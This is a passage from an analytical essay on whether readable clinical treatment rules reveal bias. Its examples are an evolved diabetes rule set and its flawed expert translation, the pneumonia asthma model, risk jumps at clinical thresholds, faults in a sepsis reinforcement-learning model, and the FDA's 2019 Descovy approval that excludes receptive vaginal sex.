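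A search for sensitive words would therefore flag four terms, two of which do nothing. It would take arithmetic to find out which two.

### The expert's plain-English version

The researchers gave the rules to an expert, who removed redundancies and translated the rest. The paper does not include a case-by-case check of the result. The third column below comes from working through every printed condition as shown above. "First", "second" and "third" refer to the order of the diagnoses in the patient's record.

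| Rule | Treatment | Who meets the printed conditions | The expert's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | metformin-pioglitazone | nobody | respiratory problem but no neoplasm (tumour) |
| 2 | glyburide | everyone except ages 10–20 | any age except 60–70 |
| 3 | glipizide-metformin | everyone except patients whose first diagnosis is digestive and whose second is not diabetes | diabetes diagnosis |
| 4 | pioglitazone | everyone whose third diagnosis is not circulatory | circulatory diagnosis |
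| 5 | tolazamide | everyone except newborn admissions | newborn admissions |
| 6 | insulin | everyone except newborn admissions, ages 30–40, patients whose third diagnosis is musculoskeletal, Asian patients, patients sent by a court or the police, and Hispanic patients who did not come through the emergency room | ages 30–60 with a musculoskeletal diagnosis, not Asian, not sent by a court or the police, admitted in emergency |
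| 7 | glipizide | everyone else | everyone else |

Only the default line of the expert's translation matches the printed rule. The expert translated Rules 4 and 5 into their opposites. The translated Rule 4 gives pioglitazone to patients with circulatory disease, although the drug can cause or worsen heart failure. The translated Rule 5 gives newborns tolazamide, a pill for adults with type 2 diabetes. The translated Rule 3 applies to every patient in the data, because the data included only patients diagnosed with diabetes.

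Rule 1 never applies, because it requires a yes-or-no feature to be greater than 33. If 33 is a misprint for 0.33, the rule requires a neoplasm, and the translation again reverses that condition.

Misprints probably don't explain the rest. The 2022 preprint and the later version of the paper have the same comparison signs and numbers. Reversing every ≥ sign would make Rules 4 and 5 match the expert's translation, but it would also turn "not Asian" into "Asian". In Rule 6, the musculoskeletal, Asian and court conditions all have the same form, but the expert translated one as having the characteristic and the other two as not having it, so no single correction would make all three match the translation.

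The worst error for detecting bias is in the condition on Hispanic patients. The paper's text shortens it to "emergency", and the plain-English translation likewise requires only that the patient "was admitted in emergency". A clinician who reads the translation will find the condition on Asian patients but cannot find the one on Hispanic patients. Yet *EVOTER* recommends the translation as the version in which biases are easier to see.

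The researchers also report that the expert judged the rule set to be a meaningful treatment policy. The translation differs from the printed rules and prescribes tolazamide to newborns, so it is hard to know which version the expert was judging.

One expert's slips are weak evidence about readers in general, whom other researchers have tested in experiments, but they show that a translation needs checking. Rule 6 uses 12 yes-or-no features, so a short program could try all 4,096 combinations and list those on which the rule and its translation disagree. The later version of the paper suggests that large language models could translate the rules, and their translations would need the same check.

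### When several rules apply

Even a correct translation would not determine which drug a patient gets, because most patients meet the conditions of several rules. For example, a 65-year-old woman who is neither Asian nor Hispanic, with heart disease as her first diagnosis, diabetes as her second and kidney disease as her third, meets the printed conditions of Rules 2 to 6, which recommend five different treatments. An Asian woman with the same record meets the conditions of Rules 2 to 5.

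| How the software might choose | Woman who is not Asian | Asian woman |
|---|---|---|
| the first matching rule decides | glyburide | glyburide |
| the last matching rule decides | insulin | tolazamide |
| every matching rule counts | all five treatments | the same treatments without insulin |

The printed list does not show which of these is right. EVOTER's grammar allows each action to carry a certainty number that could break ties, but the diabetes rules have none. If the first matching rule applies, the condition on Asian patients has no effect, because every patient who meets Rule 6 also meets Rule 5. If the last matching rule applies, the condition determines whether a patient gets insulin. To find out, an auditor would have to run the software on pairs of patients who differ only in race.

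The default, by contrast, should never apply, because to reach it a patient would have to be a newborn admission aged between 10 and 20.

The paper's rule set for heart failure leaves the same uncertainty about sex. Several of its 47 rules contain the condition

0.10 × creatine phosphokinase < 0.43 × sex,

which looks like a question about a blood test. If the blood values run from 0 to 1, as the ranges printed for other features suggest, everyone with a 1 for sex meets the condition and everyone with a 0 fails it. It is a condition on sex alone. One rule combines it with a comparison of platelets and blood pressure, while another uses that comparison by itself and leads to exactly the same action. Patients coded 1 for sex can therefore trigger both rules, and whether that changes their treatment depends on how the software combines them.

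### A predicted success rate of 99%

The 99% is a prediction, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The conditions are so broad that most patients get the same treatment however the software resolves overlaps between rules. If it applies the first matching rule, everyone outside the 10–20 age band gets glyburide. Doctors would very likely have noticed if a familiar drug sent 99% of patients home and kept 99% from coming back. The search far more likely found a weakness in the predictor.

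Any search that scores candidates with an imperfect model is prone to this. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of avoiding readmission on each of the 21 treatments, and the predictor's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The largest of 21 such errors averages about 19 points, so the treatment that looks best will have a predicted success rate of about 79%, although it is no better than the others. Evolution repeats this selection many times, favouring rule sets that prescribe treatments the predictor overrates.

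The predictor's 80% accuracy gives little reason to trust the rules. If that figure refers to readmission, guessing "no readmission" for every patient would be right about 60% of the time. The test also compared predictions with what happened under the drugs that doctors chose. A predictor could do well on it by using age and earlier hospital visits and ignoring the drug, and its estimates for other drugs could still be badly wrong. Rule 5 recommends tolazamide for almost everyone, but tolazamide was already an old drug by 1999. If few patients in the records took it, the predictor had little data on how well it worked.

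The records also cover only drugs given during the hospital stay, so Strack and colleagues could not track what patients took before admission or after discharge. The drugs patients take at home may matter more for readmission, since it happens after they leave. Confounding is another problem, and Strack and colleagues warn that their analysis of these records "cannot address cause and effect".

In the cart experiment, rules evolved with a surrogate were almost identical to rules evolved on the task itself, and *EVOTER* presents this as evidence that the approach works. But unlike the diabetes surrogate, the cart surrogate learned from random actions in a simulation, so there was no confounding. The researchers could also test the finished cart rule, which they could not do with the diabetes rules.

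Similar doubts apply to the claim that using readable rules barely reduces performance. In the heart-failure experiment, the best rule set had a death rate of 10.8% and the best neural network 10.7%, but both figures come from a surrogate. The two "interventions", ejection fraction and serum creatinine, are measurements of the heart and kidneys rather than treatments.

Shahrzad and Miikkulainen later summarise the diabetes result by writing that the top policy "achieved" 99% on both goals, without the word "predicted". A reader of the summary could easily mistake the figure for actual patient outcomes.

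### Is the condition on Asian patients medically valid?

The researchers use the condition on Asian patients as their example of a bias that readable rules reveal. They then describe it as medically valid in this case but do not give the medical reason.

Evidence for it would have to show that insulin works differently in Asian patients. For a group g, the relevant quantity is

Δ(g) = E[Y(insulin) − Y(alternative) | g],

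the average gain from insulin over the drug the patient would otherwise get. The condition makes sense if this gain is positive for other patients and zero or negative for Asian patients. A difference in outcomes alone is not enough. If 70% of Asian patients and 60% of others avoided readmission without insulin, and insulin added 5 percentage points in both groups, race would help to predict readmission but would be no reason to withhold insulin from anyone.

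A randomised trial with enough Asian patients could estimate both gains. Hospital records are weaker evidence because race can be linked to outcomes for reasons unrelated to drugs. For example, Strack and colleagues found that the relationship between where patients went after discharge and whether they soon returned differed by race (P < 0.001). A predictor trained on these data could learn this pattern, and evolution could then produce a rule based on it.

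Race might also be a proxy for something missing from the records, such as weight, which was absent for 97% of the admissions. Asian people tend to develop type 2 diabetes at lower weights than white people. If weight is what matters, a rule that used it would suit individual patients better than one that uses race.

A more basic objection is that the data include patients with any kind of diabetes, but none of the printed conditions separates type 1 from type 2. People with type 1 need insulin to survive, whatever their race. If Rule 6 determines who gets insulin, the condition on Asian patients can't be valid as written, even if it suits some patients with type 2.

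The condition on Hispanic patients received no such defence, presumably because it was missing from the translation. It's hard to think of a medical reason why a Hispanic patient should need insulin after arriving through the emergency room but not after a doctor's referral.

### Deleting a condition

Still, readable rules have the advantage that experts can edit them. An expert who deletes "0.18 × gender ≥ 0.38 × Asian" from Rule 6 knows exactly how that rule changes. Asian patients who meet the remaining conditions now qualify for insulin, and nothing changes for anyone else. A neural network has no single line to delete, because the influence of race can be spread over many weights.

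But the expert has to edit the printed rule. Someone working from the translation would delete "not Asian" but leave the condition on Hispanic patients in place, because the translation renders it as "admitted in emergency". Replacing the condition with that translation would be worse, because no one admitted another way could then get insulin under Rule 6.

Deleting both conditions would stop Rule 6 from using race directly, though proxies could remain. For example, if courts and the police send some racial groups to hospital more often than others, the condition on court referrals would still exclude more patients from those groups. Shahrzad and Miikkulainen also mention the option of imposing fairness constraints while the rules evolve.

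An edited rule set is also a new treatment policy, so the old score no longer applies to it. Evaluating it starts with counting how many patients in each group would now get a different drug. If the first matching rule decides the treatment, no patient's drug changes, and the edit only makes the rules look better. If the last matching rule decides, the edit moves Asian patients who meet the other conditions from tolazamide to insulin, and someone has to estimate how that affects their health.

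The predictor that scored the original rules is a poor tool for this, since the search may have kept the condition on Asian patients only because an error in the predictor raised its score. Deleting the condition could then lower the predicted score even if the change helped real patients. A better estimate would use the recorded outcomes of Asian patients whose doctors gave them insulin, adjust for the doctors' reasons for prescribing it, and check the result on patients from other hospitals.

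## Pneumonia and intensive care models whose faults were found by inspection

A pneumonia project from the mid-1990s offers much better evidence for inspection than the diabetes rules, where the expert who translated them introduced mistakes that reading was supposed to catch. In the pneumonia project, a readable rule exposed a fault that could have led to deaths. The project tested machine learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe the project and reanalyse some of its data in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. A prediction of death becomes a treatment rule once a hospital admits everyone whose predicted risk is above some limit.

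### The asthma rule

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each characteristic. On another dataset they led by about 0.02. (The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

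Another method, less accurate than the networks, learned if-then rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of dying for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. Caruana retells the story in a 2017 conference abstract, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, and remarks that nobody needs medical training to question such a rule. The team's doctors, when asked, thought the pattern was probably real. They consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so patients with asthma usually went straight into hospital and often into intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds in lecture slides that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

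Some invented numbers show the danger. Suppose 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die if sent home but only 8% die in intensive care, while 11% of other patients die under their usual care. The records then show 8% against 11%, and a model trained on them will treat asthma as protective. If a hospital uses the model to decide whom to send home, it will send asthmatics home, where 20% of them die. In the notation used earlier, the model estimates

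E[Y | X],

the death rate under the care patients actually received, whereas the hospital needs to know

E[Y(home) | X],

the death rate if it sent them home. Testing the model on more patients would not expose the mistake, because those patients received the same care and the prediction would be right for them.

The team decided not to use the neural networks on patients and chose logistic regression instead. It knew how to remove the asthma problem, for example by retraining a network without the asthma feature, but nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. In a hypothetical example from Caruana and colleagues, pregnant women with pneumonia also receive aggressive care, so a network might rate pregnancy as protective and recommend sending them home. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could see the asthma weight and change it.

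The explanation for the pattern rests on the doctors' judgement, since nobody could ethically send asthmatics home to test it. Still, the case is good evidence that inspection can find faults. The rule was short, it contradicted common knowledge, and the people who saw it could ask doctors who knew how hospitals treated such patients.

### How an additive model displays a term and lets experts repair it

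By 2015 hospitals no longer had to give up so much accuracy to get a model they could read. Caruana and colleagues used a generalized additive model, which predicts the probability of death p from

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The left side is the log odds of death. Each fⱼ is a curve of any shape for one characteristic, such as age. Each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of characteristics, such as age and cancer, and appears as a heat map. To predict a patient's risk, the model adds one value from each graph to the baseline β₀. Each one-point increase in the total multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. Researchers sometimes call such models glass boxes, because the graphs are the whole model and not a description fitted to it afterwards.

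The data covered 14,199 patients with 46 characteristics each, and 10.86% of the patients died. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They also trained and tested models on a much larger set of hospital records, to predict which patients would return within 30 days.

| Method | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
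| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, single characteristics | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The additive model also learned the asthma pattern. An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw its graph. Suppose the term lowers the log odds by 0.2. An asthmatic patient whose other characteristics imply a 10% risk then gets a prediction of 8.3%. Deleting the term restores the 10%, and redrawing it to raise the log odds by 0.3 gives 13%. Each term's graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one leaves the average prediction roughly unchanged.

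The expert can't determine from the records whether +0.3 is right, because few asthmatics in them went without intensive treatment, so the correction has to come from medical knowledge. Deleting the asthma term may also leave part of the problem in place, since wheezing and chronic lung disease are common among asthmatics and have their own terms. If the researchers retrained the model without asthma, the curves for related characteristics would shift to make up for it, and deleting race from a model has the same weakness.

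### Telling faults in the data, the model and the care apart

The graphs also revealed two suspicious terms that the 1990s project had not recognised. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, possibly because these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, later measured both effects, along with that of asthma, in pneumonia records from the same era. Chest pain was associated with more than 30% lower odds of death, asthma with 20% and chronic lung disease with 18%. The original team had therefore missed the strongest of the three patterns. Presumably asthma stood out because people know it is bad for the lungs, while chest pain has many causes and people have no firm expectation about it.

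Inspection can miss discrimination because readers recognise a suspicious term by comparing it with what they already believe. They may not notice a pattern that fits their expectations, including their prejudices.

A strange curve can also have several causes, and the remedy depends on which one it is. The pneumonia graphs contain examples of each:

| What the graph shows | Probable source | Remedy |
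|---|---|---|
| The curve for heart rate is flat from 40 to 120 beats a minute | Data: the records code normal rates as 0, so there are no patients in this range | Obtain the real measurements |
| Asthma lowers risk | Data: the records reflect the treatment that asthmatics got | Edit the term, or find evidence about less intensive care |
| Risk drops after age 100 | Model: it fitted noise from very few patients | Smooth the curve or merge the oldest ages |
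| Risk jumps at about age 86 | Possibly care: doctors may treat people over 85 differently | Investigate, and change the care if necessary |

The last row is the closest to a finding of discrimination, but Caruana and colleagues caution that the jump could also be an artefact, because the estimates are less certain at those ages. They suggest checking whether it persists in another sample of patients. If doctors do treat the very old less well, smoothing the curve would be the wrong response, because the model would understate a real danger and the patients would still get worse care.

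A person can read every graph in the pneumonia model, which has 56 terms. The readmission model has more than 4,000, based on 3,956 characteristics of 195,901 patients. Caruana and colleagues therefore show the six terms that add most to the risk of each of three patients. This helps a doctor understand an individual prediction, but a faulty term that lowers risk, as asthma did in the pneumonia model, would not appear on these lists.

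### Jumps in risk at round numbers

Lengerich and colleagues used this kind of reading to look for faults in medical practice. They fitted additive models to four datasets. One covers pneumonia patients at 78 hospitals in 23 American states in 1987 and 1988. The other three, with 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospitalisations, are successive releases of MIMIC, a database of intensive care patients at a single Boston hospital. The evidence about how care changed over time therefore comes from one hospital.

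Treatment thresholds can show up in the risk curve. Suppose a blood marker runs from 2 to 6, and the risk of death without treatment is 5% times the marker. With treatment, the risk is 12% at every level. Doctors should then start treating at 2.4, where the two risks are equal. If they wait for the round number 4, patients at 3.9 have a risk of 19.5% and patients at 4 have a risk of 12%. The risk curve drops suddenly at 4, so the sicker patients just above the threshold look healthier than the less sick ones just below it. If doctors follow the threshold only loosely, the drop becomes a hump.

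The researchers wrote two statistical tests to find these shapes automatically. The test for jumps draws a straight line across the gap and compares how well the curve fits the patients' outcomes with and without it. The test for humps detects where a rising curve starts to fall. The researchers ignored the opposite shape, a dip in the middle, because it usually marks a healthy range.

Several patterns appeared at familiar cut-offs. In the pneumonia data, the risk of death rose abruptly when systolic blood pressure fell below 80. In all three intensive care datasets, the risk rose as blood sodium climbed above the healthy range of 135 to 145, but fell at 150. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. In the newest release, treatment with water and electrolytes also increased around 150, which supports the idea that doctors treat severe cases vigorously and milder ones too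 little.

Creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, shows a similar pattern. The widely used APACHE II severity score treats risk as rising with creatinine, but in the newest data risk peaks at moderately high values of 3 to 5 mg/dL and then falls sharply. Continuous dialysis becomes much more common at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that more patients with moderate values might benefit from it. Alternatively, many patients with very high values may have been on dialysis for years, so a high reading is normal for them rather than a sign of a new emergency. Settling this would take a prospective study, and the researchers say their causal interpretations need such studies.

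In the pneumonia data, the risk for men levels off at a blood urea nitrogen (another kidney measurement) of about 40 mg/dL, while the risk for women rises smoothly from 30 to 50. Lengerich and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors applied the threshold more strictly to men. They could see the difference because they drew a separate curve for each sex; a single curve would have averaged it away. The separate curves still don't show which sex got better care.

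In the oldest intensive care data, risk jumped at ages 50, 55 and 60, but it rises more smoothly in later releases. The increase at age 80 appears in all three releases. The creatinine hump grew between the second and third releases, possibly because treatment for the sickest patients had improved.

### Do only readable models reveal these patterns?

Supporters of glass-box models make the broader claim that every accurate model learns such patterns, but people can see them only in readable models. The first part of this claim holds well for large effects. The asthma pattern appeared in the rule learner, the logistic regression and the additive model, and Lengerich and colleagues report that the misleading effects of chronic illness do not depend on the type of model. Caruana and colleagues write that the 1990s neural networks had "certainly" learned the asthma pattern too, but this is an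 inference, since they do not describe a test.

The claim is weaker for sudden jumps. Caruana and colleagues only assume that other accurate models contain the jumps in the age curve. Lengerich and colleagues say they chose tree-based models because smoother ones, including neural networks, miss such jumps. But they also report that neural networks predicted about as accurately as their own model, so an accurate model may smooth over a jump that is visible in a readable model.

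The second half of the claim is also too strong, because anyone with access to a neural network could change each patient's asthma entry from no to yes and record how the predicted risk changes. Testing all 46 characteristics would take 46 such experiments, plus more for combinations. With a readable model, users don't have to think of asthma first. That advantage was decisive in the 1990s project, because nobody had planned to check whether asthma lowered the predicted risk.

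### Simulated patients in a sepsis model

Some treatment rules are too complicated to understand by reading them. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018 for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It sorts patients into 750 states using 47 measurements and treatment variables, and every four hours it recommends one of 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The recommendations would fit in a table with 750 rows, but a doctor couldn't tell what kind of patient each row described.

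The system learned its rule by reinforcement learning, which looks for the sequence of decisions with the highest reward, here survival for 90 days. It relied on a surrogate model that estimates how patients move from one state to the next under each treatment. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the system with records from 20,090 intensive care admissions and had a clinician examine the patient courses that the surrogate model simulated.

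The researchers looked for states where the rule recommended far more aggressive treatment than doctors usually gave, and for patients whose simulated outcome was much better than the real one. For each chosen patient, they simulated five courses and compared them with the full medical notes. When something looked implausible, they checked whether it also occurred in the rest of the data.

The first patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Doctors treating patients in her state most often gave 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressor, but the rule recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor. Her notes showed no need for blood pressure support, and the extra fluid could have harmed her lungs. In two of the five simulations, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving the drug. The second patient died of respiratory failure with advanced lung cancer, but in all five simulations he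 was alive after 90 days, having received little more than restricted fluids and vasopressors.

These cases led the researchers to three faults. The first was that simulated stays ended too early. The system follows each patient for at most 20 steps of four hours, and if the patient is still in intensive care then, the data record the eventual outcome as though the stay had ended. The surrogate model doesn't track how long a patient has stayed, so it spreads these artificial endings over all the earlier steps. For example, if a patient stays in one state for all 20 steps, the model estimates a 1-in-20 chance of leaving at every step. About 23% of the simulated stays would then end within the first five steps, even though the average stay would still be 20 steps.

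An average can hide this kind of fault. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) defended the model in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* by reporting that simulated courses lasted 14.51 steps on average, compared with 14.42 in the data. Ji and colleagues compared the whole distributions and found far too many short stays in the simulations.

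The second fault was that the rule recommended high vasopressor doses that few patients had received. In the first patient's state, all six patients who got the recommended treatment survived, compared with 148 of the 161 (92%) who got the usual one. That difference could easily be chance, because if the true survival rate were 92% under both treatments, all six patients would survive about 60% of the time. Ji and colleagues also looked at the 100 states where doctors had chosen the recommended treatment least often. Doctors' most common choice included no vasopressor in 99 of these states, while the rule recommended a vasopressor in 87.

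The third fault was discharge while still on vasopressors, which clinicians would normally avoid. Among stays that ended in survival, 4.9% of real ones and 52.8% of simulated ones ended with a vasopressor in the last four-hour block. The data include only the highest dose in each block, so a patient who came off the drug early in the block looks the same as one still on it at the end. The artificial endings at step 20 probably made the problem worse.

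All three faults came from how the researchers prepared the data or built the model, so better doctors would not have prevented them. The fixes are to use real discharge times, shorten the time blocks and penalize the model for recommending rarely used treatments. The data also had a further gap, since the system had no information about the second patient's cancer.

Komorowski and colleagues had told earlier critics that a single patient's course proves nothing and that their system was far from ready for clinical use. Ji and colleagues agree that their two cases prove nothing on their own, so they also counted cases. But neither way of choosing patients takes sex or race into account. To look for discrimination, a team could simulate courses for men and women with similar notes, but the surrogate model's errors would affect that comparison too.

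In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) examined their own rule, learned from the same database, and found the opposite bias, against aggressive treatment. When one state mixes very sick patients with healthier ones, confounding makes less treatment look better. The researchers reduced the problem by redefining the states so that each grouped patients with more similar conditions and treatment, but the new rule still recommended the highest vasopressor doses less often than doctors gave them. Since both teams used the same database, the opposite biases probably come from choices such as how to define a state.

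Newer systems do not necessarily make this kind of checking easier. In *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment*, Kumar, Saran and colleagues (2026) combine three models to choose a treatment, then have a language model explain the choice. The language model receives the chosen treatment as part of its input, so its explanation is post-hoc. It could write a fluent justification for giving the bypass patient a vasopressor, and a doctor who read only that text might never learn that the recommendation was based on six patients.

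### Models of what doctors already do

Researchers can also look for faults in clinical practice by modeling doctors' decisions directly. Such a model predicts which treatment a doctor will choose for a given patient, whether or not that treatment is best. Matsson (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*, argues that these models can help describe and check practice if they are both accurate and readable.

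Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, propose using learned treatment rules to look for unequal treatment in sepsis. They would train a model on the treatment of one group, such as men, and apply it to women with the same measurements. The difference between the predicted treatment and what the women received would suggest how sex affects care. They plan the same comparison for race, insurance and changes in national guidelines.

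So far the study is mostly a plan. It reports that the model predicts doctors' choices fairly well (an AUC of 0.83), but it gives no results for the planned comparisons between groups. In its plots of average treatment over time, women tend to receive less vasopressor than men, but the plots do not adjust for how sick the patients were, so they can't distinguish undertreatment from milder illness. Because the prediction model is a neural network, any finding would come from comparing groups rather than from reading the model.

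In *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?*, Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues (2024) compared how well readable models and neural networks predict doctors' choices in Alzheimer's disease, rheumatoid arthritis, sepsis and a chronic lung disease. The best readable model roughly matched a neural network in all four. In arthritis, a decision tree reached an AUC of 96.5%, and the network 96.8%.

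These figures are less impressive than they look, because doctors usually continue the current treatment. In arthritis, predicting from the previous treatment alone gave an AUC of 94.7%. Decisions where a doctor changes the treatment matter most for a bias check, and a near-optimal tree for these needed about 30 end points. The researchers say people may find a tree that size hard to understand as a whole. A simpler model tended to confuse a rare combination of drugs with more common ones, so an auditor who relied on it could miss unusual treatment of a small group.

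In 2025, Matsson and colleagues also used trees of this kind to build treatment rules from doctors' most common choices. For sepsis, the estimated value of their rule was based on the equivalent of 64 patients out of about 2,300, compared with 2 to 19 for rules learned by reinforcement learning. For arthritis, the equivalent was 406 patients, compared with 3 to 7. The arthritis rule also had a better estimated outcome than current practice, though this estimate assumes that the records include everything that influenced the doctors' choices.

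A decision tree that copies doctors' most common choice can turn a moderate inequality into an absolute one. Suppose doctors give a drug to 70% of men and 40% of women with the same symptoms. If the tree splits patients by sex, it will treat all of the men and none of the women. A reader would see that immediately, but a tree that splits patients by weight instead could widen the gap in much the same way without mentioning sex.

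## Two treatment rules in use that name sex: an HIV prevention pill and blood thinners

Two treatment rules that doctors use today explicitly take sex into account. The American approval of an HIV prevention pill leaves out people who have receptive vaginal sex, and a common score for deciding who needs a blood thinner adds a point for being a woman. A reader can spot either term quickly but then has to decide whether it is a bias.

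A drug regulator wrote the first rule after a divided committee vote, and cardiologists built the second from studies of stroke. Although neither rule was learned from data by an algorithm, both are useful for testing inspection because each is short enough to follow in full and the evidence behind it is public. Researchers also later ran trials of the HIV pill in the people the approval had excluded, which seldom happens with a learned rule.

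### The 2019 approval of Descovy

Descovy is a daily pill that combines emtricitabine and tenofovir alafenamide. Doctors first used it with other drugs to treat HIV. People without the virus can take such pills to avoid infection, which is called pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP. An older pill, Truvada, contains a different form of tenofovir. Truvada's 2012 approval for prevention applies to people of any sex and to any type of sexual activity, according to POZ's *FDA Approves Once-Daily Descovy PrEP*.

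Collins (2019), in *US approves F/TAF for PrEP (Descovy)*, reports that Gilead, which makes both pills, applied to market Descovy for prevention in adults generally, including women. Endpoints News' *FDA AdCom backs Gilead's move to expand Descovy label* reports that the regulator's outside advisers voted 16 to 2 in favour of approval for men and transgender women who have sex with men, but 10 to 8 against including cisgender women, for lack of data.

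On 3 October 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Descovy to prevent HIV-1 infection from sex in at-risk adults and adolescents who weigh at least 35 kg, "excluding those who have receptive vaginal sex". The agency explained that the pill's effectiveness "in this population has not been evaluated".

That wording contains neither "women" nor "female", so a program that searched for those words would find nothing, but a human reader sees at once that the exclusion mostly affects women. The type of exposure is an imperfect proxy for sex. According to POZ, the approval includes women at risk through anal sex and excludes transgender men at risk through vaginal sex. It is still a much closer proxy than the weight limits in the learned HIV rule.

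### Who took part in the trial

The approval relied on a randomised trial called DISCOVER. Gilead's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, the official label for doctors, lists 5,262 men and 73 transgender women in the trial, all of whom had sex with men. The FDA's announcement gives a total of 5,387, probably because the label counts only people in the main analysis. Seven of the 2,670 people on Descovy acquired HIV, compared with 15 of the 2,665 on Truvada. The ratio of the two infection rates was 0.47, with a confidence interval from 0.19 to 1.15, which showed that Descovy was not meaningfully worse.

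The trial included no cisgender women, so FDA's reason was accurate in 2019. But the approval covers three groups that the trial did not include: adolescents (the youngest participant was 18), women at risk through anal sex, and men whose only risk is sex with women.

The trial included only 73 transgender women. The label reports similar results across gender identities, but at the trial's overall rate of 0.25 infections per 100 person-years, one would expect about 0.3 infections among 73 people followed for some 20 months. That is too few to show whether Descovy and Truvada differ in this group.

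FDA was therefore willing to extend the results to some people for whom it had no direct evidence. Its choices make sense if the tissue exposed to the virus matters more than a person's age or sex, because the trial included anal sex and insertive partners. FDA also had reason to be cautious about vaginal exposure, because some trials of Truvada in women had found no benefit and researchers had measured different levels of tenofovir in vaginal and rectal tissue. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention still advises in *Preventing HIV with PrEP* (2026) that pills reach full protection after about 7 days for receptive anal sex and 21 days for receptive vaginal sex.

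The tissue theory has since lost some support. MIMS's *Daily oral PrEP regimen remains protective in cisgender women despite missed doses* points out that nobody has firmly established a link between drug levels in tissue and protection. It cites an analysis in which women who took four to six Truvada doses a week had nearly 90% less risk of HIV, and suggests that adherence rather than biology may explain why women did worse in earlier trials. AVAC's *Evolving Oral PrEP Guidance for Cis Women* (2026), from an HIV prevention advocacy group, takes the same view of both pills.

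Officials have also accepted the same drugs for women who may already have been exposed to HIV. For adults and adolescents in that situation, CDC guidance lists emtricitabine and tenofovir alafenamide, with a third drug, among the preferred treatments. The guidance rates the certainty of the evidence as very low, and its recommendation does not distinguish between vaginal and anal exposure.

### PURPOSE 1, a trial in women

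Gilead later tested Descovy in women. aidsmap's *HIV acquisition in women with good adherence to TAF/FTC PrEP is rare* (2025) describes the trial, PURPOSE 1, which enrolled 5,338 cisgender women in South Africa and Uganda. The trial compared Descovy and Truvada with lenacapavir, an injection given every six months. About two-fifths of the women received lenacapavir, two-fifths Descovy and one-fifth Truvada.

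No group took a placebo. To estimate how many infections would have occurred without any drug, the researchers looked at women who had volunteered for the trial but already had HIV, and worked out how many of them had been infected in the previous year.

| Drug | Approximate number of women | New infections | Rate compared with the background estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenacapavir | 2,135 | 0 | no infections |
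| Descovy | 2,135 | 39 | 16% lower |
| Truvada | 1,070 | 16 | 30% lower |

The reductions for the two pills were small enough to be due to chance. Someone who read only this table might conclude that Descovy hardly works in women and that the FDA was right to exclude them.

But most of the women did not take the pills regularly. If a pill prevents 90% of infections in people who take it and only 20% of women do, the reduction for the whole group is

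0.20 × 0.90 = 18%,

which is close to what the trial found. (This assumes that women who take the pills and women who don't face the same risk.) Blood tests support the explanation. Flavia Kiweewa of Makerere University examined the infections in the Descovy group and found that all but two were in women who took fewer than three pills a week. One of those two had caught a virus resistant to both drugs. She estimated that women who took at least two pills a week had an 89% lower risk.

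This estimate is less reliable than a randomised comparison because the trial assigned women to a drug at random, but the women chose how often to take it. Women who take a pill every day may also use condoms more often or have fewer partners who might have HIV, which would make the pill look more effective than it is. aidsmap adds that the equivalent figures for women who became infected on Truvada were missing, so the analysis can't show which pill protects better when women miss doses.

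A smaller trial ran into the same difficulty. McCormack, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *A comparison of F/TAF and F/TDF as HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis*, randomly assigned 1,380 people in Uganda, Tanzania and South Africa to one of the two pills for about six months. Of these, 87% were cisgender women. There were three infections on Descovy, or 0.86 per 100 person-years, and two on Truvada, or 0.56. The researchers put the rate without either pill at 2.59, using people they had followed before the trial. The share of Truvada's benefit that Descovy achieved was therefore

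(2.59 − 0.86) / (2.59 − 0.56) = 0.85.

With only five infections, the interval runs from 0.31 to 1.66, so Descovy could have prevented a third as many infections as Truvada or many more. Drug levels at week 8, measured in part of the sample, suggested that only 23% of participants took two or more tablets a week. With so few people taking the pills that often, the pills could hardly have cut infections by two-thirds, so the participants were probably at lower risk than the earlier group. McCormack and colleagues could not show that Descovy was as good as Truvada, but they still see "compelling evidence from multiple studies" that it works "regardless of sex".

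### The label after the trials

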